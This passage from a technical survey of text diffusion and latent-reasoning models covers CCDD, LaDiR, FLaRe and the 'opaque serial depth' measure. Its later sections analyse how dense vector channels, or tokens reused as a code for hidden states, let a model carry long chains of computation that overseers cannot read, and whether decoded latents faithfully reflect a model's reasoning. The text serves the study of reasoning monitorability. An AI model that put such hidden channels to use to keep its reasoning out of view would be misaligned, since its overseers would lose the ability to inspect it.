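If the step halves σ, the vector moves 37.5% of the way. The step adds no fresh noise. To save computation, the practical sampler draws one token from the prediction and uses that token's embedding instead of the average.

Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in sampling temperature, which controls how random token choice is, could reverse how models ranked, so they compared models by their whole curves of fluency against variety. On web text, CANDI beat MDLM at 8, 16 and 32 network runs and matched it at 64.

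Pynadath and colleagues' purely continuous models worked reasonably well on text split into characters but failed with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This fits their explanation, but Plaid and LangFlow handle large vocabularies without masks. Both use self-conditioning, which Pynadath and colleagues think may supply the missing clean neighbors.

### CCDD: a second canvas for the whole text

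Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (CCDD), give every position a noisy vector, whether its token is visible or not. Usually the vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding, a pretrained encoder whose vector for each token also depends on the surrounding text. CCDD uses 32 numbers per position. The forward process masks tokens with probability t and separately computes

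z_t = √(1 − t) z₀ + √t ε,

where z₀ is the encoder's vector.

One network reads the partly masked tokens and the noisy vectors, and predicts the missing tokens and the noise in the vectors. Its loss is the token loss plus the squared error on the noise. Each reverse step updates the tokens by the masked diffusion rule and the vectors by an ordinary diffusion update, with or without fresh noise. Both updates use the old tokens and the old vectors, but the program computes them separately, so a new token and its new vector may not match until a later step.

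| | CADD | CANDI | CCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vector represents | The missing token's embedding | The missing token as a one-hot vector | The encoder's vector for that position |
| Where the noise is | Masked positions | Masked positions | All positions |
| Training loss | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens and vectors |
| Fresh noise at each step | Yes | No | Optional |

The next table compares the perplexity of MDLM with that of two sizes of CCDD. MDLM and the smaller CCDD each have 92 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The larger CCDD has 104 million and does roughly two to four times as much computation in each part of a layer.

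| Text and encoder | MDLM | CCDD, equal size | CCDD, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1B, Qwen3-Embedding | 39.17 | 29.22 | 28.50 |
| Web text, Qwen3-Embedding | 33.78 | 29.18 | 21.90 |
| Web text, RoBERTa | 27.39 | not given | 24.56 |

The headline reduction of more than 35% comes from the larger network. When the networks are the same size, the reduction is 25% on LM1B, a collection of single sentences, and 14% on web text.

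### When the answer leaks into the score

Even the equal-size comparison probably favors CCDD. Its vectors come from the complete text, so they contain information about the words the network has to predict. Without correction, the equal-size model reaches a perplexity of 11.67 on web text.

For the scores in the table, Zhou and colleagues set the encoder's vectors at masked positions to zero before adding noise. But the encoder had already read the whole text, so the vectors at visible positions may still contain traces of the masked words. RoBERTa has a mask symbol, so with RoBERTa they encode the masked text instead, which prevents this leak. The gain is then only 10%, even with the larger network. RoBERTa may also be a less useful encoder, so the leak may not explain the whole difference.

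Shariatian and colleagues demonstrate the effect with artificial strings of zeros and ones. One hidden number sets the probability of each digit, and the digits are otherwise independent. The lowest loss a predictor can achieve from this number alone is 0.5075. Their model, which also receives a vector computed from the string, reached 0.4109 with diffusion noise in the vector and 0.2558 without it. It could go below 0.5075 because the vector contained details of the particular string.

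Pynadath and colleagues avoid likelihood comparisons for hybrid models because scoring only the tokens gives the hybrid an unfair advantage, and including the vectors' likelihood means comparing probabilities over different kinds of objects.

Text generation is a fairer test, because the model has to produce its own vectors. Zhou and colleagues report that CCDD with 8 steps writes more predictable text than MDLM with 256. In their 512-step test, the same CCDD network had an average log loss under a separate language model of 8.38 with its vectors and 9.06 without them, compared with 9.19 for MDLM. (Their text reverses the two CCDD labels, but their formula supports this reading.) The trained network clearly relies on the vectors. However, these losses correspond to perplexities of several thousand, whereas other studies report about 100 for MDLM, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret.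 The pretrained encoder may also give CCDD knowledge that MDLM never received.

Which model does better also depends on the amount of computation. Shariatian and colleagues' own model adds a small set of denoised vectors to a masked canvas. With 16 vectors for 512 tokens and 1,600 billion operations, its generative perplexity was 139, compared with 298 for MDLM. With 12,800 billion operations, MDLM did better, with a perplexity of 82 compared with 98. CANDI's lead also disappears as the number of steps grows, which suggests that the vectors mainly help when the model writes many tokens at once. CADD's lead at 4,096 steps doesn't fit this pattern. Its fresh noise may help it use extra steps, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

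### Puzzles in two or three steps

Zhou and colleagues also trained 6-million-parameter models on puzzles. They compared CCDD with a masked model and with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and passes hidden states from one pass to the next. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Steps or passes | Sudoku | 3-SAT (logic puzzles) | Countdown |
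|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2 | 88.6 | 39.2 | not given |
| Masked | 20 | 99.9 | 87.0 | 52.0 |
| Looped transformer | 2 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 |
| CCDD | 2 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.8 |
| Looped transformer | 3 | 100.0 | not given | 68.2 |
| CCDD | 3 | 100.0 | not given | 73.7 |

CCDD solves more puzzles in two steps than the masked model does in 20, even though it passes its state forward only once. The vectors may carry part of a calculation to the second step, or they may help the model fill in many positions consistently. Comparing final answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

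### What the expressivity proofs establish

Zhou and colleagues claim that continuous diffusion is more expressive than both discrete diffusion and looped transformers. They assume networks with the same architecture and number of parameters, and a well-behaved continuous process with some noise.

Zhou and colleagues compare continuous and discrete diffusion by the distribution of the carried state at a fixed noise level. A canvas of tokens has only finitely many possible values, so no discrete model can exactly reproduce the smooth probability density of a vector with Gaussian noise. They conclude that the continuous family strictly contains the discrete one.

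The proof shows only that the two families differ. Under its assumptions, every continuous distribution has a density, so none can be concentrated on finitely many points, and neither family contains the other. A continuous model can still closely approximate a discrete one with very narrow peaks. The result concerns intermediate states, while users see only the final text, which is discrete in both cases. Zhou and colleagues accept that the practical gap may be small.

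Their argument about looped transformers is a short construction. Let Φ be one pass through the looped layers. A deterministic diffusion sampler with T equal steps computes z′ = z + v/T, where v is the direction given by the network. Choosing

v = T(Φ(z) − z)

makes z′ equal to Φ(z), so each denoising step reproduces one pass. But this requires a network that can output any direction. A network trained to remove noise has to point towards clean text, and the intermediate states of a useful calculation need not look like noisy text. The construction shows what the update rule allows, not what denoising training will produce.

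Zhou and colleagues also prove the converse, that a looped transformer that knows the current step can imitate a deterministic diffusion sampler as closely as desired. Diffusion has a strict advantage only when its sampler adds random noise and the looped transformer has none, and even then the advantage concerns the random path. If the looped transformer also receives noise, their final outputs can in principle match.

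### Testing the information-loss lemma

To show that masked diffusion loses information, Zhou and colleagues compare the logits ℓ with the token x sampled from them:

I(ℓ; x) ≤ H(x) ≤ log V < h(ℓ).

Here I is the information the token gives about the logits, H is the token's entropy, V is the vocabulary size, and h is differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. The first two inequalities are correct.

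The last inequality doesn't hold in general, because differential entropy depends on the units. A number uniformly distributed over an interval of length 1 has a differential entropy of zero, but over an interval a thousandth as long it has about −10 bits. The assumption behind the lemma also fails for an ordinary masked model. There are finitely many canvases, so the network can produce only finitely many sets of logits, and their differential entropy is minus infinity.

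Sampling loses information, and mutual information can measure how much. In the earlier example, the network predicts either [0.49, 0.51] or [0.20, 0.80]. If both are equally likely, identifying the prediction takes one bit of information, and the sampled token preserves about 0.07 bits of that.

That figure still doesn't measure how much useful information is lost, meaning what the old logits would add about the correct text once the next canvas is known. An ideal masked model loses none, as explained earlier, and the lemma doesn't measure the computation that a real model loses.

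### How this differs from passing a hidden state

In Loopholing, the carried hidden state has no prescribed meaning. The vectors in CADD, CANDI and CCDD represent a known target, and training creates their noisy versions from real text. In the earlier example of 3 × 12 − 7, Loopholing's hidden state can store 36 while the network still predicts the answer, 29. In CADD, a vector at the answer's position should point towards "29". With the main sampler, the network can add 36 to that vector only by making "36" its most likely token there. A developer who records these tokens and the random noise can reconstruct all the carried vectors.

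CCDD's predicted vectors can carry more information because they needn't correspond to single tokens. If the encoder's vector for "29" reflects the calculation that led to it, the training target may contain some information about 36. Training treats any other use of the vector as an error.

Fresh noise can also gradually erase such a trace. In the CADD step above, the new vector keeps only an eighth of the old one, so changing one of the old numbers by 1 moves the new number by 0.125, less than half the standard deviation of the added noise. The deterministic samplers of CANDI and CCDD avoid this loss. But unlike Relay, none of the three designs trains through successive denoising steps, so no step is trained to store something that only a later step needs.

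## Diffusion over compressed representations of text

In latent diffusion, an encoder network compresses a passage into a small set of vectors, called the latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into text. A diffusion model learns to generate latents from noise, and the decoder then converts them into text. Each denoising step passes only vectors to the next, because no tokens exist until the decoder runs.

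In embedding diffusion, every vector belongs to one position, and a program can round it to a token at any time. A latent vector may describe part of a whole sentence, so turning it into text requires a trained decoder.

The encoder and decoder often form a variational autoencoder. For a text r with latent z, training minimizes

−log p(r | z) + β KL(q(z | r) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term penalizes the decoder for failing to rebuild the text. In the second term, q is the distribution of latents that the encoder assigns to r, and KL measures how far q is from standard Gaussian noise. The weight β is often tiny.

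### Early versions

Latent Diffusion for Language Generation and PLANNER, both from 2023, denoised latents smaller than the text, then decoded them into text from left to right. Both were designed to produce fluent text, and they do badly at reasoning. In *LaDiR*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods with Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of mathematics problems. The methods averaged 15.7% and 13.6%, against 41.3% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning.

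*TEncDM* (Shabalin, Meshchaninov and colleagues, 2024) keeps one vector per token but takes the vectors from BERT's last layer, where they also reflect the surrounding words. On short stories, this lowered generative perplexity to 29.1, from 48.9 with BERT's token embeddings. The sampler makes small errors over its 50 steps, so the researchers trained the decoder on slightly noisy vectors and let it use the context to correct those errors.

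### Combining several levels

A latent can also guide a masked model. *DiLaDiff* (2026) trains an autoencoder whose decoder is a masked diffusion model. If the latent already determines whether the subject is "she" or "they", the masked model can sample each position independently without producing a mismatch such as "she sell".

Ollu and Komodakis denoise the group vectors described earlier alongside the token vectors, which combines levels without compressing the text. They form the groups by clustering the embeddings of a trained model, so tokens with similar roles usually share a group. A group is easier to recognize through noise than an exact token. Half of the information about a group is available at a noise level of 1.13, compared with 0.89 for a token, so each level gets its own noise schedule. Each token determines its group, so the model can discard the group vectors at the end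 without losing information. They suggest that later models could add coarser levels, up to whole sentences.

### STAR-LDM: planning the next passage

STAR-LDM, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, built on GPT-2 Large, uses a single vector of 768 numbers as a plan for the text to come. It works in three stages:

1. The model reads the prompt.
2. It starts from a random vector and denoises it in 50 steps, using the prompt as context.
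3. It writes the continuation from left to right, with the finished vector as a guide.

The training target comes from Sentence-T5, an existing encoder that represents the meaning of a text in one vector. The program splits each training text at a random point, encodes the second part and adds noise to that vector. The model learns to remove the noise and to write the second part from the noisy vector. It has 956 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

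On eight multiple-choice tests, STAR-LDM averaged 47.6%, compared with 43.6% for GPT-2 Large and 46.7% for Pythia, a left-to-right model with 1.4 billion parameters. It scored 49.8% on CommonsenseQA, against 36.6% for GPT-2 Large, but did worse on three of the other tests. For each question, the program encodes every candidate answer with Sentence-T5 and uses the diffusion model to rate how plausible it is. The model generates no plan in this process, so the scores don't measure its planning.

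STAR-LDM uses the plan when it generates text. An AI judge preferred its endings for 200 short stories to those of GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time for coherence and common sense. On web text, STAR-LDM's Mauve score was 94.6, compared with 85.2 for GPT-2 Large. The comparison models did not receive STAR-LDM's extra training, which may explain some of the difference. Most of the improvement in generative perplexity came in the first 15 to 20 denoising steps.

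Lovelace and colleagues tested what a plan contains by giving the model the opening "I went to the carnival and" with the Sentence-T5 vector of a known continuation. The vector mainly raised the probability of content words, such as "gold fish" in a story about winning a pet. Small classifiers can also detect the tone of a noisy plan well enough to steer it. Neither result shows whether the plans the model generates itself contain reasoning steps.

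### LaDiR: reasoning in blocks

LaDiR represents as latents the reasoning that a model would otherwise write out before its answer. Each sentence of the reasoning is a block, which a fine-tuned language model encodes into four vectors of 512 numbers each (six vectors in the paper's description of its mathematics experiments). A frozen copy of the original model decodes the vectors.

Four vectors replace 22 tokens on average, but this reduces only the number of positions. Specifying 22 tokens from Llama's vocabulary takes about 370 bits, while the four vectors take up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. The vectors therefore have plenty of room for information that isn't in the sentence.

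The model denoises the first block in 50 steps, then the second with the first as context, and continues until it predicts that it is ready to answer. One worked example has seven blocks, so the model runs 350 denoising steps before it generates any text.

After the autoencoder is trained, the reasoning model trains in two stages. In the first, it receives the encoder's latents for the earlier blocks and learns to denoise the next block and write the answer. In the second, it generates all the latents itself, in 10 steps per block, and the gradient from the answer loss passes back through those steps. Unlike in ordinary embedding diffusion, the model can therefore learn to prepare information in an early step for use in a later one. Both stages also keep the denoising loss, which pulls the latents towards those the encoder produces from real reasoning.

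The table compares LaDiR with the same base model trained to write out its reasoning or, for Countdown, its solution. The base model was Qwen3-8B for the coding tests and Llama 3.1 8B for the others.

| Test | Written text (%) | LaDiR, first stage only (%) | LaDiR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics tests, average | 41.3 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 57.8 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 43.8 | 30.7 | 46.2 |
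| Four coding tests, average | 69.3 | not given | 74.5 |
| Countdown, four numbers | 46.7 | not given | 76.6 |

The model succeeds on mathematics only with the second stage, although the additional training may account for some of the gain. MGDM, the small masked model designed for puzzles like Countdown, still did better on that task, with 91.5%.

More steps also raise scores, by an average of 11.7 points across the mathematics tests from 5 to 10 steps and by another 9.8 from 10 to 50. With 10 steps, LaDiR took about as long as the model with written reasoning and scored about the same on MATH, so its advantage on that test comes from running longer.

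### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

A latent that preserves every detail of a text can be harder to generate, because a diffusion model answering a question has to produce all those details from the question alone. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained 66 autoencoders on solutions to school mathematics problems and found almost no relation between how well they rebuilt the text and how well a diffusion model reasoned with their latents. Going from 8 to 32 vectors per solution raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4%, but the diffusion model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%.

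Both groups therefore damage the encoder's input and its latents during training, so that nearby latents decode to the same text. Adding noise to the latents raised LaDiR's GSM8K accuracy from 68.3% to 84.2%. Longer texts remain difficult, and *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to produce latents that both encode long passages and suit diffusion.

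Ouali and colleagues' FLaRe encodes all the equations in a solution, but not the sentences around them, as eight vectors of 512 numbers. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it solved 57.4% of GSM8K problems in two denoising steps and 68 milliseconds, while a model that wrote out its reasoning solved 59.3% in 267 milliseconds. With 20 steps, FLaRe reached 59.1% but took longer than the other model.

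Ouali and colleagues also rebuilt LaDiR at this size. The rebuilt version scored 40.6% on GSM8K, compared with 62.5% for their own model with written reasoning. The original LaDiR matched written reasoning at 8 billion parameters, but the rebuilt version differs from it in several details, so the smaller size may not be why it did worse.

### Decoding the reasoning midway

Kang and colleagues ran LaDiR's decoder at several points during denoising. In one Countdown puzzle, the model had to reach 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25.

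| Noise level | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43 + 8 = 51, 54 − 24 = 30, 51 + 30 = 81 |
| 0.6 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 27 = 27, 52 + 27 = 79 |
| 0.5 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 28 = 80 |
| 0.25 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 29 = 81 |

Each row is a draft of the entire solution. The first has correct sums but uses 8 and 24, which the puzzle doesn't provide, and later drafts replace the wrong numbers. In a similar example from GSM8K, the first decoded text is a sentence about the ages of "Alice" and "Bob", and a few steps later the names and the multiplication match the question.

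These drafts can look more orderly than the latents behind them because, as Ouali and colleagues point out, a decoder that writes one token at a time can turn a slightly wrong latent into a well-formed solution. The decoded text can also differ from what the model uses. In an example about 110 gold and silver coins, one decoded block wrongly calls x + 30 the number of silver coins, yet the next block has the right equation. The decoder may have garbled a correct latent, or the model may have worked out the relation again from the question.

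For Countdown, Kang and colleagues switched off separate answer generation and graded the decoded text as the model's answer, so the latents must have contained the solutions. They give only worked examples of the intermediate drafts, however, and don't test whether later steps depend on what those drafts contain.

### Whether the answer follows the decoded reasoning

Ouali and colleagues tested this on finished latents. For each of 824 GSM8K questions, they made a twin that differs in one number. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model has to give his age in three years, which is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19. They generated a latent for each twin, inserted it into the original question, and checked which answer the model gave.

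Before its final training stage, FLaRe gave the twin's answer in 40% of all pairs when the twin's latent was inserted. In most of the remaining pairs, the inserted latent was already wrong. Among pairs where the model normally solves both questions, it followed the inserted latent 91% of the time. The answer therefore depends heavily on the latent.

The text decoded from the latent also contained the twin's values 81% of the time in pairs where the changed number affected an intermediate result. This rose to more than 90% when the model gave the twin's answer. For CODI, a left-to-right model that feeds its hidden states back as input and has no trained decoder, the figure was about 40%.

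A match still doesn't prove that the text is complete. The model that writes the answer reads the latent directly, so it can use details that don't affect the decoder's output. With one denoising step, the fully trained FLaRe answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but only 36.6% of the decoded solutions ended in the right answer. So on at least a fifth of all questions, the model was right although the decoded solution didn't end in the right answer. The model also receives the question, which the decoder doesn't, and it answers 39.3% correctly even without a latent, so some of those right answers may depend little on the latent.

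A stricter test would decode the latent into text, encode that text again and have the model answer from the new latent. This would remove any information that the original latent held but the text did not, so any drop in accuracy would measure how much the model had relied on that information.

### What training on answers changes

The autoencoder ties latents to text only as long as later training keeps the model's latents close to the encoder's. A loss on the answer alone rewards any latent that leads to the right answer, whether or not the decoder can decode it.

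FLaRe's final stage trains on 100,000 new questions that come with answers but no reasoning. It backpropagates the loss on the answer through ten denoising steps, as in LaDiR. It also decodes the model's latents into solutions, keeps those that end in the right answer, and encodes them again as targets for the diffusion model. The table shows the effect on GSM8K, with 20 denoising steps unless noted.

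| Measurement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer is right | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| Decoded solution ends in the right answer | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Own answer is right, one step | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| Decoded solution is right, one step | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| Decoded text has all the reference solution's intermediate results in order | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Answer follows the twin's latent, pairs normally solved | 91.4 | 76.1 |
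| Answer is right despite a latent from another question | 5.9 | 21.6 |

With 20 steps, the latents remained as readable as before, but the answers depended on them less. The model more often answered from the question instead of an inserted latent. The decoded text can therefore still describe the latent accurately even when it less reliably shows how the model reached its answer. With one step, the gap between the model's accuracy and that of its decoded solutions also grew, from 15 points to 20.

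This stage doesn't show how answers alone would affect the latents, because the re-encoded solutions and some of the original training data keep pulling the latents back towards text. Ouali and colleagues removed each influence separately, which had little effect on accuracy, but they never removed both at once.

Reinforcement learning can remove that pull. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of LaDiR that puts all the reasoning into one block of, for example, 64 vectors, and rewards it only for the final answer text. For each question, the model generates several latents in about 10 steps each and writes several answers from every latent. A latent's reward is the average over its answers, so one bad answer doesn't count too heavily against good reasoning. LaDi-RL scored 9.4 points higher on code and 5.7 points higher on mathematics than reinforcement learning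 on written reasoning. Its reinforcement learning objective has no term for reconstructing text, so the latents could drift until the original decoder decodes them incorrectly.

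## How much serial computation can go unwritten

LaDiR can run 350 denoising steps before it writes a word. A plain masked model may run its network just as often, but it writes intermediate results into the text as it goes. Opaque serial depth measures this difference as the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable state. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah defined it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) to make precise the argument that ordinary chatbots have to write out part of any long chain of reasoning.

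### Counting operations instead of layers

The simplest measure would be the number of layers, but it isn't always clear what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates, with arrows leading from inputs to outputs. A gate may do one of two things:

- combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them or by taking the larger one;
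- apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. The earlier example of adding 64 numbers in pairs has a depth of 6. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies its activation function, which adds 2 to the depth. The second multiplies, sums four products in two rounds, and applies the function again, which adds 4. The output multiplies and sums in the same way but has no activation function, which adds 3, for a total depth of 9.

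Many circuits compute the same function f, and the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P).

The circuit's size may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. Without that limit, every function would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could compute it. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3, a family of left-to-right models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

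Many runs of a model can be treated as one large circuit, with some points marked as readable. A path ends when it reaches a readable point, and the depth is the length of the longest path. In a chatbot, every written token is a readable point, so no path is longer than one run. The same holds for text diffusion if the tokens on the canvas count as readable. In that case, k denoising steps have the depth of a single run, however large k is. If a model instead feeds its last hidden state back in and writes nothing, there are no readable points between runs, and the depth grows with every run.

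### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points are marked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the final choice to whoever applies the measure, but they suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state at a point alone. The other is to look at what training rewarded at that point. Training on human text gives tokens roughly the meanings people give them, although other training goals can weaken this correspondence.

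Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They work at Redwood Research, an organization that studies AI safety. Under their rule, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- pretraining taught the model to produce text, code or other human media at that point;
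- the possible outputs are still the ones that pretraining gave meaning to, with no added vectors or invented symbols;
- the developers haven't changed the model so that it treats these outputs as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own hidden states.

The learning signal from later computation also must not pass back through the point. Sheffield and colleagues call the depth between points rooted in natural language NLS depth.

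The rule is based on how developers built and trained a model, not on how legible its reasoning turns out to be. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can know in advance, and they recommend measuring legibility separately.

### One pass or sixty-four

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

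depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Nearly all of it comes from sums, since adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds. In each layer, a path passes through three sums over the width d, one over the inner width of the feed-forward part, one over the length of an attention key, and one over the S positions that attention reads. The inner width is usually 4d, which gives the fourth log₂ d and 2 more rounds. A key usually has 128 numbers, which takes 7 rounds. Another 8 gates cover everything else, and 2 + 7 + 8 makes 17.

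For a network with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 4,096 tokens, both logarithms are 12. One run then has a depth of

32 × (4 × 12 + 12 + 17) = 32 × 77 = 2,464.

If the model takes 64 denoising steps and passes only tokens and masks between them, the opaque serial depth is still 2,464. If it also passes dense vectors from the end of one run to the start of the next, the depth is about 64 × 2,464 = 157,696, and doubling the number of steps doubles it. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 to the depth of a run, one for each layer.

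According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000, so the figure for the dense channel is more than nine times the current maximum. They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by about 22% a year as developers scale them up. At that rate, a 64-fold increase would take about 21 years.

The two groups' figures can't be compared directly. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. One reason is that the gates Sheffield and colleagues use can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often replace several. The short formula gives 1,976 for the same model, a good approximation. The ratio between two models' depths is more informative than either depth alone, if both were calculated by the same method.

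The next table applies Redwood's rule to the main channels. Sheffield and colleagues classify LLaDA, Dream, Plaid, CADD and DiffusionGemma themselves. The other entries follow from their rule.

| What passes between steps | Example | Readable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and masks | LLaDA, Dream | Yes | Pretraining gave the tokens their meaning |
| Noisy embeddings | Plaid | No | A noisy vector is not text |
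| Soft embeddings | DiffusionGemma | No | An average of several tokens is not in the vocabulary |
| Hidden states | Loopholing, Relay | No | The vectors are not tokens, and Relay also trains through them |
| Second canvas of vectors | CADD | No | Noisy vectors run alongside the tokens |
| Autoencoder latents | LaDiR | No | The vectors are not text, and training passes back through them |

Writing tokens at every step doesn't lower the depth of the last five designs, because the longest path can go through the vectors instead of the tokens. A key-value cache keeps the depth the same as one run's, as long as each layer reads only what the same layer stored. In a model that writes in blocks and passes only tokens from one block to the next, only the steps within a single block add to the depth.

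### Borderline cases and narrow channels

CADD is a closer case than the table suggests, because a developer could print the tokens that its main sampler adds to each carried vector. But the vector sums embeddings from several steps, and Sheffield and colleagues specifically exclude such sums because nothing in ordinary text corresponds to them. Diffusion-LM with clamping and fresh noise is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether a single noisy word still counts as text.

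The measure also leaves out how much information a channel can hold. In LLaDA, a soft mask with a single candidate would pass on about 33 bits per blank, compared with 65,536 for a hidden state. Both give a depth of 157,696 over 64 steps, but the soft mask would have much less room for the intermediate results of a long calculation.

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) examines this limit for networks that repeat their layers but keep only a small state between passes, and finds that the main constraint on them is memory rather than depth. Depth alone is therefore a better predictor of how much serial computation can go unwritten in Loopholing, which passes on every hidden state, than in a soft mask with a single candidate.

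### Writing a hidden state out as tokens

A token-only model can, in principle, match a model that carries hidden states. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) proved this in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* by comparing masked diffusion with padded looped transformers, which repeat the same layers and have blank positions added to the input as working space.

Let N be the length of the input, P the number of extra positions, T the number of steps or passes, and D the number of values in a hidden state. MDM[T, P] stands for all the problems that masked diffusion can solve with T steps and P positions, and PLT[T, P] for the same with a padded looped transformer. Svete and Sabharwal proved that

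MDM[T, P] ⊆ PLT[T, P] and PLT[T, P] ⊆ MDM[T, (N + P)D],

where ⊆ means that every problem in the first set is also in the second.

The first half is the easier one. A looped transformer can choose positions and tokens inside each pass, just as a masked model does in a denoising step. The second half needs a way to store hidden states on the canvas, and Svete and Sabharwal give every value in every hidden state its own token. A denoising step then works as follows:

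1. Attention collects the D tokens that belong to each position and rebuilds its hidden state.
2. The network runs the looped layers once.
3. The model writes the new values over the old ones, again as tokens.

The looped model's hidden state therefore carries over to the next step without a dense channel, but the canvas has to be D times as long. In the theory this increase is modest, because D grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a network of LLaDA's size it would be very large. One token from LLaDA's vocabulary can specify a 16-bit number, so 4,096 tokens could store one hidden state, and a canvas of 256 positions would need about 1.05 million tokens.

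This construction also requires a model that can overwrite its tokens. Otherwise, it needs new space at every step, which multiplies the canvas length by T. With 64 steps, the canvas would grow to about 67 million tokens.

Such a canvas contains only ordinary tokens, but nobody could read it as text. Redwood's third condition excludes it if developers deliberately train the model to store hidden states this way. But if a similar code emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning, the official depth would still be that of one run. A token-only bottleneck therefore keeps long reasoning readable only if the tokens also keep their usual meanings. The overhead makes a complete copy of the hidden states unlikely, but a model might need to encode only a few intermediate results.

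The equivalence assumes that every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the input, and that the width grows with log N, just enough to give every position its own label. These labels include the results of some divisions, which such a network can't compute. The equivalence also assumes that the looped transformer receives random noise at every pass, to match the random sampling in diffusion. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites the equivalence as a reason to supervise a looped network directly.

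### How many steps a problem needs

Researchers already knew much about what looped transformers can compute, so the equivalence shows how the computational power of masked diffusion depends on the number of steps. The table assumes that the canvas length can grow as a fixed power of N.

| Denoising steps | What masked diffusion can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | Only what AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of layers (the class AC⁰) |
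| Proportional to log N | All regular languages, among other problems |
| Up to a power of log N | All problems that parallel computation can solve very quickly (the class NC) |
| Up to a power of N | Nothing beyond the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize by reading from left to right. One example is the set of strings with an even number of ones. A masked model can't recognize this set in a fixed number of steps, but it can do so by combining results in pairs. For a string of 1,024 digits, the first step writes whether each of the 512 pairs has an even or odd number of ones. The next step combines these into 256 results, and the tenth step writes a single result for the whole string. The results together take up 1,023 positions.

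A left-to-right model could count through the same string one token at a time, but this would take about 1,000 runs of the model. If it writes only about log N tokens, it can't recognize some regular languages, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about circuits. Svete and Sabharwal call this the "sequentiality bottleneck" of written reasoning.

Other problems don't seem to have such shortcuts. They include evaluating a gate in a given logic circuit, finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, and deciding whether a grammar allows a given sentence. If NC and P are different, as most researchers believe, these problems can't in general be solved in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log N.

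More steps don't always help. Svete and Sabharwal proved that a masked model can't solve anything beyond AC⁰ if it fills positions in random order and predicts perfectly from every possible canvas. Such a model could already predict the answer from the prompt and a completely blank canvas, so one run would be enough. Many steps help when the model fills the easy positions first and uses their results for the harder ones. A single network can choose this order using its confidence scores.

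They report that Yuxi Liu found a similar limit for continuous diffusion. If the network removes noise perfectly, a fixed number of steps is enough, which limits the depth of the computation. Without that assumption, the model can in principle compute anything a computer can. The 157,696 operations in the worked example could therefore matter only for a network that predicts imperfectly. Every real network does so on hard problems, so the result doesn't rule out long hidden calculations.

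Like the circuit constructions of Jiang and colleagues, these are existence proofs. Svete and Sabharwal point out that their model must select the right positions at every step, and that the necessary modular arithmetic may be hard for transformers to learn.

### Adding depth inside a step

In *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the model repeats layers within a denoising step, as *dLoop* does, and passes only tokens and masks to the next step. Two layers near the start of the network run up to S times in every step, and the layers before and after them run once.

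With L layers in total and S loops, one step runs L + 2(S − 1) layers. Lee and colleagues' 12-layer network with 12 loops runs 34 layers per step. In the worked example above, 12 loops would turn 32 layers into 54 and raise the depth from 2,464 to 4,158. Unlike the depth of a model with a dense channel, this depth doesn't depend on how many denoising steps follow. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly rate looped transformers as a moderate increase when the number of loops is small.

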